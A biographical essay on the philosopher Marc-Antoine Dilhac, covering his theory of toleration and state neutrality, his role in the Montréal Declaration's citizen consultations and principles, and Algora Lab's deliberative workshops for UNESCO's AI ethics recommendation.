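# Marc-Antoine Dilhac's career in political philosophy and AI ethics

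## Education in Paris and the theory of toleration, 2002–2016

Marc-Antoine Dilhac is a French-trained political philosopher who teaches at the Université de Montréal. He is best known for starting the project that became the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles from 2017–2018. Before that, he worked for well over a decade on toleration, studying why a democracy should let people live and speak in ways their fellow citizens dislike, and what limits it should set.

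### From Paris to Montréal

Dilhac passed the agrégation in philosophy, France's competitive examination for teachers, in 2002. In 2003 he received a research master's degree from the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne for work on toleration in John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped much later political philosophy. Jean-Fabien Spitz then supervised his doctorate. These details come only from ScholarLink's *Dr. Marc Antoine Dilhac*, a biography on a site that compiles academics' profiles for applicants, and deserve some caution. The doctorate itself is better documented. According to La Vie des idées' *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, an author's note on a French review site, he taught philosophy at Paris 1 from 2003 to 2008 and received his PhD there in 2009 for a thesis on a theoretical framework for political toleration in democracy.

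His early publications stayed close to that subject. In 2006 he wrote about two concepts of toleration within political liberalism, Rawls's view that basic political principles must be justifiable to citizens who disagree about religion and the good life. He published an article on systemic discrimination and equal opportunity in 2007 and a chapter on the debate between Rawls and the communitarians in 2008. Communitarians object that liberals neglect how much communities shape the people who make choices. He returned to all of these topics in his 2014 book.

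In 2011 Dilhac won a Banting fellowship, a Canadian federal award for postdoctoral researchers, which he held at CREUM, the Montréal ethics centre that later became the Centre de recherche en éthique (CRÉ). There, according to ScholarLink, he studied toleration as a personal disposition under the philosopher Daniel Weinstock. CEPS's *Daniel Weinstock* reports that Weinstock had sat on a Quebec Ministry of Education working group on religion in public schools and had been the founding director of the province's Public Health Ethics Committee. In 2013 Dilhac became assistant professor of ethics and political philosophy at the Université de Montréal, succeeding Weinstock, as Laurent de Briey notes in *Une théorie politique et faillibiliste de la tolérance* (2017).

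The OECD's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* lists him as director of Ethics and Politics at the CRÉ from 2013, though ScholarLink has him co-leading that research area. From 2014 to 2019 he also held the Canada Research Chair in Public Ethics and Political Theory, a federally funded research professorship. The OECD, CIFAR's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, all give the same dates for the chair, but such biographical notes usually draw on the same curriculum vitae, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

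In his writing from these first Montréal years, Dilhac tended to look for the causes of political failure in institutions before people's characters. In *Corruption de la démocratie ?* (2014), his introduction to a journal issue on corruption, he complained that the legal definition reduces corruption to rule-breaking by individuals of weak morals. He wanted philosophers to consider whether a whole system could be corrupt even if nobody in it had done anything illegal. He took a similar approach to religious intolerance in *De la peur à l’intolérance* (2014), a review of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum hoped to overcome fear of Muslims through better information and a more active moral imagination. Dilhac thought she was too lenient toward politicians, who use that fear to govern, and he doubted that fear was the main cause of intolerance. He put more blame on mistaken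 beliefs about citizenship, above all the belief that it requires a culturally uniform society.

Mila's biography credits Dilhac with two books on "the politics of toleration and inclusion", dated 2013 and 2014. The first is almost certainly Guérard de Latour and Dilhac's *Étant donné le pluralisme* (2013), a collective volume of nine contributions on moral disagreement in democracies. The second is the fullest statement of his political philosophy, the single-authored *La tolérance, un risque pour la démocratie ?* (2014) ("Toleration: a risk for democracy?"), a 238-page book published by Vrin in Paris.

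### Toleration without the search for truth

Dilhac understands democracy as an ideal of inclusion. A political society should have room for citizens divided by ideology and culture, and it may exclude nobody without reasons it can justify publicly. Toleration makes this possible, and he defines it narrowly as not interfering with something despite disapproving of it. Someone who is indifferent to a neighbour's religion, or admires it, is therefore not tolerating it. On this account, citizens owe one another equal respect as persons and as holders of rights, but they don't have to respect one another's convictions.

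Dilhac builds his theory of toleration through cases. According to Julie Saada's 2015 review, *Laïcité et tolérance en démocratie*, each of his chapters opens with a real dispute: the 1925 trial of John Scopes for teaching evolution in Tennessee, the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, a French deputy who brandished a Bible in parliament during the 1998 debate on civil partnerships, and the American litigation over how long Amish children must stay at school.

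In the first chapter, on the grounds of toleration, Dilhac argues against John Stuart Mill. Mill held that because human judgement is fallible, an opinion society suppresses may be correct, and that even a plainly false opinion is useful because refuting it in public strengthens the case for the truth. Dilhac calls this justification "teleological" because it gives toleration value only so far as toleration serves the pursuit of truth. His main worry is that this makes toleration fragile, since a consistent follower of Mill would have to give it up if intolerance turned out to be the quicker route to truth. He sees this danger in the critical theorist Herbert Marcuse, who attacked moral "laissez-faire" and was prepared to limit toleration in the name of emancipation. He adds that political debates are not academic seminars, and that citizens who treat politics as a contest over truth will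 find it harder to agree on common rules for sharing public resources.

Dilhac instead derives toleration from a right, equal liberty of conscience, using Rawls's thought experiment of the original position. In it, people must agree on the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know that they will have some conception of the good life, religious or otherwise, but not which one. They are rational, in that they look for means to their ends, and reasonable, in that they have a sense of fairness. None of them would risk a principle that allowed the majority to suppress a minority's convictions, because any of them might belong to the minority. So they agree that everyone may live by their own values, within a system of liberty that is the same for all. The argument does not depend on whether anyone's values are true. Dilhac also tries to remove the Kantian elements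 of Rawls's theory, which he regards as metaphysical, so that citizens can accept the result without accepting a particular philosophy.

Dilhac derives the limits of toleration from the same foundation. Offence is not a sufficient reason to restrict speech, so a democracy must tolerate blasphemy. It may still forbid Holocaust denial, though the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Peter Singer thought it incoherent to permit one and ban the other. Following Rawls, Dilhac allows a restriction where one person's use of liberty undermines the system of liberties itself, or where there is a clear and imminent danger. Saada objected that he had not explained what sort of danger he meant, and pointed out that French courts had been stretching the comparable notion of "public order" to cover symbolic harms. Her objection is fair, because his distinction between the two kinds of speech depends on what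 counts as a danger.

### Who must tolerate, and what neutrality requires

De Briey argues convincingly that Dilhac places the duty of toleration on citizens rather than the state, although some of Dilhac's phrases, such as "tolerant institutions", suggest otherwise. On this reading, toleration presupposes disapproval, and a liberal state should neither approve nor disapprove of anyone's idea of the good life. The duty applies to people only when they act as citizens, whether as legislators, judges, voters or participants in public argument. In private, a person may still try to talk a neighbour out of a practice, but when she argues about what the law should be, she has to rely on public reason, that is, on reasons others can accept despite their different beliefs. The deputy with the Bible failed this test as Rawls framed it, although Dilhac thought Rawls's model too limited and went on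 to rank several versions of public reason.

Dilhac holds that the state owes its citizens neutrality. Philosophers had disagreed about whether neutrality and toleration are compatible, a dispute that *Tolérance et neutralité* (2009) describes. Dilhac connects the two by arguing that the state should stay neutral so that citizens can enjoy liberty of conscience. Neutrality of effects would require that public policy have no influence on how people choose and pursue their conceptions of the good. Dilhac, like Rawls, rejects this as impossible. Every school system and tax code makes some ways of life easier than others, and nobody could measure all these influences, let alone compensate for them. Neutrality of aims is more modest, requiring only that the state not design its basic political institutions to favour or handicap a particular conception of the good.

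In his fourth chapter, Dilhac finds this insufficient because Rawls had considered moral disagreement between individuals and paid little attention to culture. Unlike one person's values, a culture is shared by a large group and handed down, and it determines which options a person can see and what those options mean. De Briey gives the example of a woman's choice between family and career, which does not mean today what it meant half a century ago. Dilhac therefore follows the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka and adds cultural membership to Rawls's list of primary goods, which are the rights, opportunities and resources that people need whatever their plan of life.

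A law fixing the weekly day of rest shows what difference this makes. Legislators in a mostly Christian country could choose Sunday because most people already want it free, or even by drawing lots, without any wish to promote Christianity. The law would then pass the test of aims, but its effects would still be unequal, because a practising Christian could go to church without missing work, while an observant Jew would have to choose between the sabbath and a Saturday shift. Moving the day of rest to Saturday or Friday would only move the burden to someone else. Dilhac's remedy is to keep the general rule and grant exemptions and "reasonable accommodations", a term from Canadian law for relaxing a norm that would otherwise discriminate. An employer might, for instance, let the Jewish employee work on Sunday instead.

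In his review of Nussbaum, Dilhac traced the policy to earlier thinkers and remarked that his forthcoming book would defend very similar ideas. He took neutrality and impartiality from John Locke. Impartiality requires the state to permit for religious reasons whatever it permits for secular ones. If people in Montréal may cover their faces against the cold, for example, a Muslim woman may cover hers for her faith. He traced accommodation to Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century American defender of religious minorities, who saw that majorities tend to mistake their own customs for the common interest. Dilhac was writing in February 2014, when Quebec was debating a charter that would have barred public servants from wearing conspicuous religious signs. The charter's supporters took France as their model, and the book ends with a criticism of France's 2004 ban in schools. Because that law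 allowed small crosses but excluded symbols foreign to the majority, he argued, it turned one cultural community's dress conventions into a universal standard.

### De Briey's objections

The book received a fair amount of attention for a work of academic philosophy in French. Nathalie Maillard (2015) wrote an eleven-page critical study of it, *Comment justifier la tolérance*, and Olivier Santerre (2016) reviewed it for the Canadian Philosophical Association's journal. Saada admired how it combined argument with cases, but she wondered how accommodation would work outside the English-speaking countries that practise multiculturalism, and regretted that Dilhac had relied so heavily on Rawls. De Briey, a philosopher at the University of Namur who described a long-standing, friendly disagreement, examined the theory's structure in the most depth.

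He began with the separation of politics from truth. Dilhac faults Mill for resting toleration on fallible judgements about what is true or good, but a theory of justice also consists of judgements, made by equally fallible theorists. De Briey found no explicit answer in the book, so he constructed one on Dilhac's behalf. On this account, justice might be a concept definite enough to analyse, since anyone who asks how people should share the benefits of cooperation already assumes that those people have ends and a sense of fairness. A theorist could still make mistakes in working out what follows, as in a calculation, but such mistakes would differ from the uncertainty about the good life. De Briey accepted this argument for the premises but not for the list of primary goods, which cannot be derived by analysing the word "justice". Dilhac's own work supports the objection, because he thought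 Rawls had left something important off the list.

Dilhac could answer more simply by granting the point. He objected to Mill's account of what toleration is for, and one can hold a fallible theory of justice without making toleration a means of inquiry. De Briey would reply that Dilhac's toleration is conditional too, because it lapses when liberty of conscience is in danger. That is true, but Dilhac limits toleration to protect the liberty that justifies it, whereas on the view he criticises a society could suspend toleration for some other goal.

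De Briey's other main objection concerns the day of rest. In the third chapter Dilhac rejects neutrality of effects, partly because he sees no workable way to compensate people for the effects of policies. But in the fourth he proposes exemptions that compensate minorities for those effects, which seems to bring back the principle he rejected.

Part of the answer lies in Dilhac's own distinction between the neutral justification of constitutional norms and the making of ordinary laws in a particular society. Neutrality of aims governs the basic institutions, but a day of rest is ordinary legislation, and he never supposed that lawmakers could leave culture out of that. De Briey suggests another part of the answer, that the fourth chapter is about fair access to primary goods. Dilhac (2013) had said something very close to this in *Brian Leiter, Why Tolerate Religion ?*, an earlier review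 of the American legal philosopher, who opposed religious exemptions. He wrote that an exemption corrects unequal social opportunities for cultural or religious minorities and does not breach political equality. On this reading, the theory does not commit the state to tracking every effect of every law. A man who would rather have Wednesdays free for fishing is also worse off under a Sunday law, but he has no claim to an exemption because he has not lost access to the culture that gives his choices their meaning.

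Leiter had asked why a Sikh pupil may carry a ritual dagger to school when a pupil from a rural family may not carry his father's knife. Dilhac answered that people form their identities and find their options in communal life. This reply seems acceptable as a response to the charge of contradiction, and it explains why culture should count. But a judge could not use it to decide which shared customs amount to a culture, and the rural family has customs too.

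De Briey concluded, more radically, that if people need a cultural setting to be free, the state cannot help favouring some ways of life, and would do better to do so openly, after public argument, than to leave the matter to a lottery or the balance of power between groups. He wanted political institutions to organise a continuing deliberation about the good life and to express its provisional results without coercion. Because such a state would hold views of its own, it could tolerate those who rejected them. Dilhac objects that any such scheme inflames the conflicts it is supposed to settle. De Briey called this the hardest objection to refute, because it depends on a matter of fact. He was inclined to think that open debate about the good life would strengthen social cohesion, but he conceded that where citizens regard their convictions as beyond question, it is probably wiser to keep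 such questions out of politics.

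## The turn to AI and the Montréal Declaration, 2017–2018

### From public ethics to AI

When Dilhac turned to artificial intelligence in 2017, his own city, Montréal, was already a major centre of AI research. In *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018), Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design at the Université de Montréal, describe the city's university laboratories as world-renowned and its group of start-ups as fast-growing. One of the laboratories was Mila, whose researchers came from both the Université de Montréal and McGill. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded Mila (CSPS, *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio*, 2025), and in 2018 he was scientific director of both Mila and IVADO, a Montréal data-science institute. The research organisation CIFAR had supported basic AI research in Canada through the field's "winter", when few scientists were interested in it.

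How Dilhac joined this circle is less clear. He and Bengio taught at the same university, but Dilhac and Abrassart do not say who approached whom, and they present the reasons for the project as the team's rather than Dilhac's own.

Those reasons are close to the concerns of his earlier work. Dilhac and Abrassart argue that AI brings values into conflict. Facial recognition may improve public safety but reduce individual liberty, and a device that nudges people towards a better diet may improve their health without respecting their autonomy. The two reject any fixed ranking of these values because members of a democratic society legitimately care about all of them. They assign such questions to public ethics, the field of Dilhac's research chair, in which people have to defend their proposals with arguments acceptable in a society of many values, much the same requirement as public reason.

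Dilhac and Abrassart use the example of Melody, a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses from the symptoms a user describes. Medical ethics already covers part of the problem, since doctors have settled duties to help patients make informed decisions. But Melody cannot check that the user has understood the diagnosis, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the blame might fall on the developer, the company or the body that certified the product. A society also has to decide whether it wants such chatbots or would rather train more doctors, which they regard as a matter for collective discussion.

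### The 2017 Forum and the division of labour

The project began at the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of AI, which the Université de Montréal and the province's public research funders, the Fonds de recherche du Québec, held on 2 and 3 November 2017. The university's organising committee proposed using it to launch a declaration. Dilhac and Bengio both sat on the Forum's ten-member scientific committee. They were also among the nine people who wrote the first draft, along with the Michigan philosopher Peter Railton, the McGill computer scientist Joëlle Pineau and five others. At the close of the Forum, the group presented the draft, which had seven principles, on well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The group kept the wording simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete it.

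According to the OECD's biography, Dilhac instigated the project and chaired its scientific committee. The credits printed with Dilhac and Abrassart's chapter in the 2018 report also list him as the project's instigator and head of the committee that drew up the Declaration. He directed the report himself, so the credits are not independent, but they are better evidence than the later biography because they date from the time and appear beside his colleagues' names.

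He and Abrassart were also scientific co-directors of the "co-construction", the team's name for revising the draft through workshops and consultations with citizens, professionals and experts. The workshop method came from Abrassart's urban foresight laboratory. Nathalie Voarino, then a doctoral student in bioethics, was scientific coordinator and directed the final report with the two professors. In the closing chapters of *Les chantiers prioritaires et leurs recommandations pour le développement responsable de l'IA* (Voarino, Gagné and colleagues, 2018), Voarino and Jean-François Gagné wrote about the governance of algorithms, Camille Vézy about digital literacy, Abrassart about the environment and Dilhac about diversity. Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino drafted the recommendations together.

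Earlier in 2017, Bengio had attended the Asilomar conference in California, which produced 23 principles for AI research, and had warned there about irresponsible and malicious uses of AI. He helped to write the Montréal draft, and Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018) lists him as one of the final text's eighteen authors. He also spoke for the project in public, including at a co-construction event at another Montréal university, listed as Montreal Declaration Responsible AI's *Conference on AI Ethics by Martin Gibert and Yoshua Bengio, at UQAM*. When the final version came out, Bengio (2018) wrote in *The Montréal Declaration* that AI had reached a turning point as it left the university laboratories, and that people could use the new knowledge for good or harm.

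Bengio is not credited with writing the workshop scenarios or the methodology, or listed among the workshop staff. The credits therefore suggest that he contributed to the principles and lent them his scientific standing, while Dilhac and Abrassart ran the consultation. They do not show which parts of the Declaration itself Bengio or Dilhac wrote. The two men remained associated afterwards. Mila lists Dilhac as an associate academic member, and in 2023 he and Bengio shared a stage for MTL connecte's *Conversation the advances of Artificial Intelligence and Our Collective Future*.

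### Why consult citizens?

Dilhac and Abrassart argue for consulting citizens because AI affects everyone's life, so everyone should have a say in it. Their argument rests on the plurality of values. Suppose that a medical application could cure serious diseases more effectively by using personal data without the patients' consent. Choosing between well-being and consent is a question of values, not a technical one, and experts have no special right to decide it for everyone else. The team wanted reasoned answers and recommendations with some democratic legitimacy, so an opinion poll, which records immediate preferences, would not be enough.

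They then take up two traditional objections, that the public is too ignorant to judge technical questions and that demagogues can exploit its prejudices. They answer that a group can overcome its members' biases if the organisers meet four conditions. Participants should differ as much as possible in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin, because each brings a different view of the problem. They need reliable and accessible information before they start. The discussion also needs to be moderated, either by a person or by an unexpected event in a scenario, because groups tend to drift towards more extreme versions of what they already thought. Finally, because these conditions cannot hold in a very large assembly, the organisers should repeat the exercise in many small ones.

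The last condition draws on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and all judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 35 per cent of the time. Dilhac and Abrassart expected well-organised deliberation to raise participants' chances of being right above 50 per cent. They conceded that deliberation breaks the condition of independence, because participants influence one another, and hoped to compensate by increasing the number of groups.

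That is only a partial remedy, because the tables used a shared set of scenarios, introductions and booklets, and a slant in these could have affected many tables at once. Condorcet's theorem also assumes that a question has a correct answer, which fits poorly with the argument from plural values and with Dilhac's earlier warning against treating politics as a contest over truth. But the case for consulting citizens can be made without the theorem, on the grounds that if the choice belongs to everyone, everyone should take part in it, even if experts would choose better.

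Experts had a supporting role. Ethicists were to ensure good conditions for the discussion, clarify the issues and tell participants when an argument was known to be mistaken or biased. The chapter calls this enlightened accompaniment, although judging arguments gave the ethicists considerable power. Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledged that experts have biases too, especially overconfidence in their own forecasts, and had them join the tables as citizens to reduce their authority over the other participants.

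### The workshops of 2018

The workshops ran from February to October 2018. Three-hour "citizen cafés" took place in public libraries, and full-day meetings in Montréal and Québec City brought citizens together with experts and interest groups. Another workshop took place in Paris on 9 October. Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran looser discussions in other public places. At the Maison d'Haïti in Montréal, school pupils and pensioners discussing a scenario about a smart refrigerator began to talk about cooking as an expression of affection, which nobody had raised in the other consultations on that scenario.

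Dilhac and eight others wrote the scenarios, and participants debated eighteen of them between February and May. All were set in Quebec in 2025 and concerned health, education, policing and justice, the smart city or work. In one, a man learns that his "digital twin", a person with a similar health profile, has been diagnosed with depression. In another, a teacher hands out bracelets that measure her pupils' attention. Participants at each table identified ethical problems that might arise in 2025, then worked back to measures Quebec could adopt between 2018 and 2020.

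Dilhac and Abrassart closely follow one discussion group at a library, where eight citizens spent three hours discussing self-driving cars. In the scenario, the cars normally travel at 25 km/h but may reach 50 km/h on some main roads, which the city has lined with barriers. Cyclists protest against this loss of public space by throwing themselves in front of the cars, confident that an "altruistic" setting will protect them. Then a man secretly switches his wife's car to an "egoistic" setting, and the car seriously injures a protester.

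The participants wrote their concerns on sticky notes, discussed them for about 45 minutes and voted with coloured stickers. They chose three: that hackers could attack a centralised traffic system, that the cars could serve rich districts better than poor ones, and that people could lose spontaneity and freedom of movement. Dilhac and Abrassart found the result especially interesting because it went beyond the question of whom a car should hit in an accident, the focus of MIT's Moral Machine experiment. However, the scenario had pointed the group in that direction, since it was written to start a discussion about sharing the street.

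Participants at the table proposed training in "collective vigilance" modelled on the driving licence, a committee of different interests with the power to decide on incidents and injustices, and a review of the city plan during the transition. Finally, they wrote an imaginary newspaper front page for 13 March 2020, reporting that Quebec's public libraries had launched a course in "autonomous mobility literacy". The course covered sharing the street, the settings of the algorithms and how to get involved in the city's decision-making committee.

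The final recommendations include a broader version of the library idea. Recommendation 3 calls for spaces in public libraries and similar places where people can get training, try out technology and take part in public life online. Voarino and colleagues attribute the wider idea of popular digital education partly to citizens in the workshops and partly to earlier reports by other bodies. They do not trace the recommendation to this table, and the organisers had chosen libraries as venues because they already expected libraries to have a key role in the deployment of AI. The eight participants had wanted a committee that could take decisions itself, but Recommendation 1 proposes an independent body that would monitor AI, consult citizens and inform political decisions.

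### From seven principles to ten

People could also answer an online questionnaire or submit a written brief. Quebec's professional order of engineers and an AI ethics meetup group each submitted a brief, and Voarino and colleagues cite both in the chapter on digital literacy. In the autumn the team added subjects that the winter scenarios had barely covered, including the environment, democracy and propaganda. It also held discussions with students, cultural professionals and trade unionists.

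The total number of participants is uncertain. In its June interim report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018) said more than 500 people had taken part in about fifteen workshops over three months. The December report gives the same totals for the whole period to October. Either very few people joined in the autumn, or the team did not update its figures. Dilhac and Abrassart's profile of the participants is also incomplete, since its count by sex covers only 227 people.

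The drafting team then revised the text. Dilhac and Abrassart write that there was no formula for selecting the principles, and they acknowledge that the Declaration is not a transcript of the workshops. The drafters tried to reflect the expectations participants had expressed while covering the most pressing issues and keeping the values balanced and coherent.

The English version, *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten principles: well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity inclusion, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. The principles are not ranked, and 62 more specific clauses spell them out. Much of the change follows from the workshops. The June report had suggested dividing justice into diversity and equity, adding prudence and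 transparency, and paying attention to the environment. Transparency went largely into democratic participation, under which an AI system's decisions should be justifiable in language that the people affected can understand. Knowledge was no longer a separate principle. Solidarity had not been on the June list, but it protects the human relationships in care and other services that participants had wanted to preserve.

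A clause under the Declaration's autonomy principle forbids public institutions to use AI to promote or disadvantage a conception of the good life. This is very close to the neutrality of aims that Dilhac defended in his 2014 book on toleration. But the credits don't show who wrote each clause, and Railton, Christine Tappolet and Jocelyn Maclure, who shared the drafting, were also philosophers, so the clause may not be his.

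His influence is clearer in the chapter on diversity, which starts from the democratic ideal of inclusion that ran through his earlier work. He calls the unintended exclusion of part of the population a democratic failure, and exclusion through deliberate discrimination a political wrong. He also argues, on practical grounds, that uniform groups become less creative and adapt badly to change. The chapter then covers discrimination by algorithms, the data behind it and the lack of diversity in the AI profession. The corresponding recommendation is to test AI systems on different populations and to offer training programmes aimed at under-represented groups, especially women. Dilhac says the deliberations showed that diversity deserved a principle separate from equity and participation.

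### Objections and replies

Dilhac and Abrassart report many objections to the project, without naming the critics. Some asked whether it was a futile academic exercise or one manifesto too many. Others thought that writing ethical rules for AI amounted to endorsing it, or doubted that governments could or would regulate such a lucrative technology. The two organisers reply that past experience justifies this distrust, but that criticism alone will not stop or redirect innovation, so the critics should help to steer it. Dilhac and Abrassart thus assume that the technology will advance, although they had left open, when discussing Melody, whether a society should build such a system at all.

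Their figures on who took part support the critics. Men and women attended in nearly equal numbers, but a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were young adults. The team recruited many of the specialists through university networks and depended mainly on individual libraries to reach the general public. The profile does not cover ethnic origin, which the organisers had named as one of the kinds of diversity that good deliberation requires.

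It is also doubtful whether the participants' more ambitious proposals survived. At a full-day meeting in Montréal, a table of nearly ten researchers and experts, joined by one citizen, considered a logistics company that might cut 1,000 of its 3,000 jobs because of AI. They imagined a $2 billion insurance fund, paid for by productivity gains from AI, and a $10 billion fund for digital literacy. Recommendation 4 repeats the phrase "socially responsible restructuring" from the organisers' scenario, but calls only for managers and their social partners to learn how to carry one out. Voarino and colleagues state that they did not keep all the recommendations from the public consultation.

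The summary of what participants wanted changed during the year. According to the June report, most of them thought the final decision should remain with a human. The December version qualifies this with "when fundamental interests are at stake". It also drops a reference to more coercive legal measures against the influence of companies, though it still lists legal provisions first among the mechanisms that all the tables agreed on. The autumn discussions may account for these changes, but the summaries do not explain them.

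Some of the drafters had ties to the AI industry. Pineau directed a Facebook AI laboratory while she worked on the Declaration, and Bengio and two others held posts at IVADO. The Declaration opposes monopolies and would let public authorities inspect the code of private algorithms. But under one clause on responsibility, if a reliable system causes harm in normal use, it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. The glossary defines reliability as a success rate of 51 to 100 per cent. Taken literally, the clause would excuse the developers and users of a system that fails 49 per cent of the time, although the principle of prudence separately requires rigorous testing before a product reaches the market.

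The Declaration is not binding. Organisations and individuals can sign it, and Montreal Declaration Responsible AI lists 306 organisations that have, including the City of Montréal, Mila, IVADO and the AI company Imagia. Dilhac and Abrassart did not think principles would be enough. They wrote that the recommendations would require changes to the law in some fields, and they shared the worry of the European Commission's ethics advisers about "ethics shopping", in which the ethical problems of AI move to the places with the lowest standards. Recommendation 2 calls for audits of high-risk systems and compulsory certification of those that public bodies use, but companies would only be encouraged to set up ethics committees.

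Ben Wagner has criticised ethics frameworks that have no institutions behind them, but he explicitly exempted the Montréal Declaration from this criticism in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca. His criteria for a serious framework include outside participation and outside oversight. Dilhac's team had sought outside participation, but outside oversight depended on governments adopting the team's recommendations.

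## Public deliberation, advisory posts and present roles, 2019–2026

### New posts in 2019

AI became the main focus of Dilhac's work in 2019, the year after the Declaration came out. His Canada Research Chair ended, and CIFAR appointed him to a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, one of the research posts it runs under the federal government's AI strategy. He also founded Algora Lab at the Université de Montréal that year. According to Mila, the laboratory combines several disciplines to study the ethics of AI and develop a deliberative approach to governing it.

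The dates of the chair and the laboratory come from biographical notes, but his memberships are better documented. Dilhac (2019) listed them in a conflict-of-interest declaration in *Enjeux de l’éthique de la recherche en innovation numérique*, the slides for a talk on 24 October. He belonged to the CRÉ, Mila, Obvia (a Quebec-based international observatory on the societal impacts of AI) and the federal government's advisory council on AI. The government had created the council that year, appointing researchers and business leaders to advise on how Canada could build on its strengths in AI, spread the economic benefits and keep the technology in line with Canadian values.

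### Opening research ethics to citizens

In the same slides, Dilhac argued for what he called a deliberative ethics of research, starting from two studies of faces. Wang and Kosinski reported that neural networks could detect sexual orientation from photographs more accurately than people could. The researchers had processed more than 35,000 photographs, and Dilhac asked where these had come from, where the data on people's sexuality were kept and what would happen to them once the project closed. Wu and Zhang tried to infer criminality from facial images, which Dilhac described as a return of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face.

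Dilhac thought that an ethics concerned only with the treatment of research subjects was too narrow for work on AI. He looked to two precedents, the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki on medical research and the Asilomar principles of 2017. Medical ethics recognises several values, including well-being, autonomy, justice and confidentiality, and he wanted a similarly pluralist ethics for AI that would also identify socially desirable aims. He thought civil society should help develop it alongside researchers.

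Under his proposal, a project needed approval by an ethics committee, experts from other disciplines with training in ethics, and non-academic participants with a connection to it, such as patients, their families and the professionals who work with them. Involving people with no connection to the project was desirable but not required, and researchers could do so through occasional workshops or a standing citizens' panel. His example was Autism Glass, a Stanford project that uses smart glasses to help autistic children recognise emotions. He asked about the views of people who were neither patients nor relatives, and about bias in the software. The example was a good one because such glasses also read the faces of people who never agreed to take part.

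This led Dilhac to ask whether citizens who deliberate about research are its subjects, in which case the deliberation would need ethical approval too. He suggested obtaining their consent, anonymizing the data and meeting in public places. But the slides are only an outline, and he did not explain what should happen if the citizens objected to a project that its ethics committee had approved.

### The UNESCO dialogue of 2020

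Algora Lab had its first large test the following summer, when it helped UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, consult on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's member states had decided in November 2019 to draw up a recommendation on the subject, and a group of experts produced a first draft in May 2020, with 58 policy recommendations under eleven strategic actions. UNESCO then consulted on the draft through an online survey that drew more than 800 responses, regional meetings with more than 500 participants, and a series of deliberative workshops, which Algora Lab and Mila organised under the name Open Dialogue on AI Ethics.

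The fullest account is *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021), written by seven members of the team, including Dilhac. Its first author, Pauline Noiseau, had run discussions for the Montréal Declaration as a student. The team had planned to meet people in person, but the pandemic moved almost everything online. The revised plan, described in Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics*, was to hold some 60 online workshops in 25 countries. The team held 48 sessions with 611 people from 54 countries. UNESCO gives a figure of about 500 people, and neither it nor the team explains the difference.

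Because the team had only about a month, it relied on local facilitators found through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks. It trained each one individually, and they helped recruit participants, led the discussion in a language and manner familiar to the group, and wrote a summary. As in Montréal, each discussion began with an illustrated scenario about a future use of AI. Participants then judged whether the relevant recommendations in UNESCO's draft covered the main ethical questions in the scenario, suited the case and could be applied in practice. They could also propose new wording or new policies.

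The 37 full workshops had 287 participants. Each was planned for a group of eight to ten people, who would spend two and three-quarter hours on a single theme, such as education, the environment or access to data. The other 324 participants attended eleven "délibinaires", a cross between a deliberation and a webinar, which lasted about two hours and accommodated many more people at once. Noiseau and colleagues concede that this format let people express opinions but left too little time for them to reconsider their views or reach a common decision. Just over half of the 611 participants therefore did not deliberate in the team's full sense of the word.

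The participants were also an unusual group. Men and women took part in almost equal numbers, and 41 per cent of those who answered a follow-up survey said they belonged to a marginalised group. But 73 per cent had a university degree, 65 per cent of respondents were between 18 and 34, and nobody without an internet connection could join. Noiseau and colleagues reply that they were looking for arguments on which people converged, not a representative sample of the world's population. This aim is reasonable, but they also report that agreement was clearest in countries that held several sessions, where participants had similar levels of education, social class and knowledge of AI. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect the participants' similar backgrounds.

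Indigenous participants from several countries made a more serious criticism at their own session. They described UNESCO's consultation as tokenistic, and some felt that the agenda and even the results had been fixed in advance. They also objected to meeting so late in the process and asked UNESCO to include Indigenous peoples from the beginning. The team largely accepted these criticisms. It acknowledged that it was working within an institutional framework and on a document written without Indigenous advice, and said it had tried to include such criticism in its report to UNESCO.

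The Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* describes the dialogue's method as the same co-construction used for the Declaration. Algora Lab's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a guide to deliberation, defines co-construction as engaging citizens throughout the process of forming and creating ideas. The UNESCO dialogue falls short of that standard because participants discussed a draft that experts had already written.

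Noiseau and colleagues also considered a more general objection from political theory, that official deliberation can make people accept a technology by turning a political conflict into a polite search for consensus. They cite a French consultation on nanotechnology whose organisers excluded a man for refusing to compromise. He believed the technology served only to control living things for private profit. To reduce this danger, Algora Lab asked facilitators to record irreconcilable positions, although most workshops reached agreement. It also organised two sessions for women and non-binary people, supported one for members of the Mi'kmaq nation, and held others for young people. These measures protect minority opinions within the discussion, but the institution that funds or requests the discussion still chooses its subject.

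### What reached UNESCO's Recommendation

The team sent UNESCO a report, and in October 2020 it invited participants and the public to discuss the changes to the draft, as Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020) records. Noiseau and colleagues name five emphases that they say the dialogue helped to bring into the second version:

- systemic inequalities of power between countries;
- the local context in which states would apply the Recommendation;
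- the way several forms of disadvantage combine, which matters for preventing discrimination by algorithms;
- additional recommendations on information and communication;
- the emotional and relational effects of AI systems.

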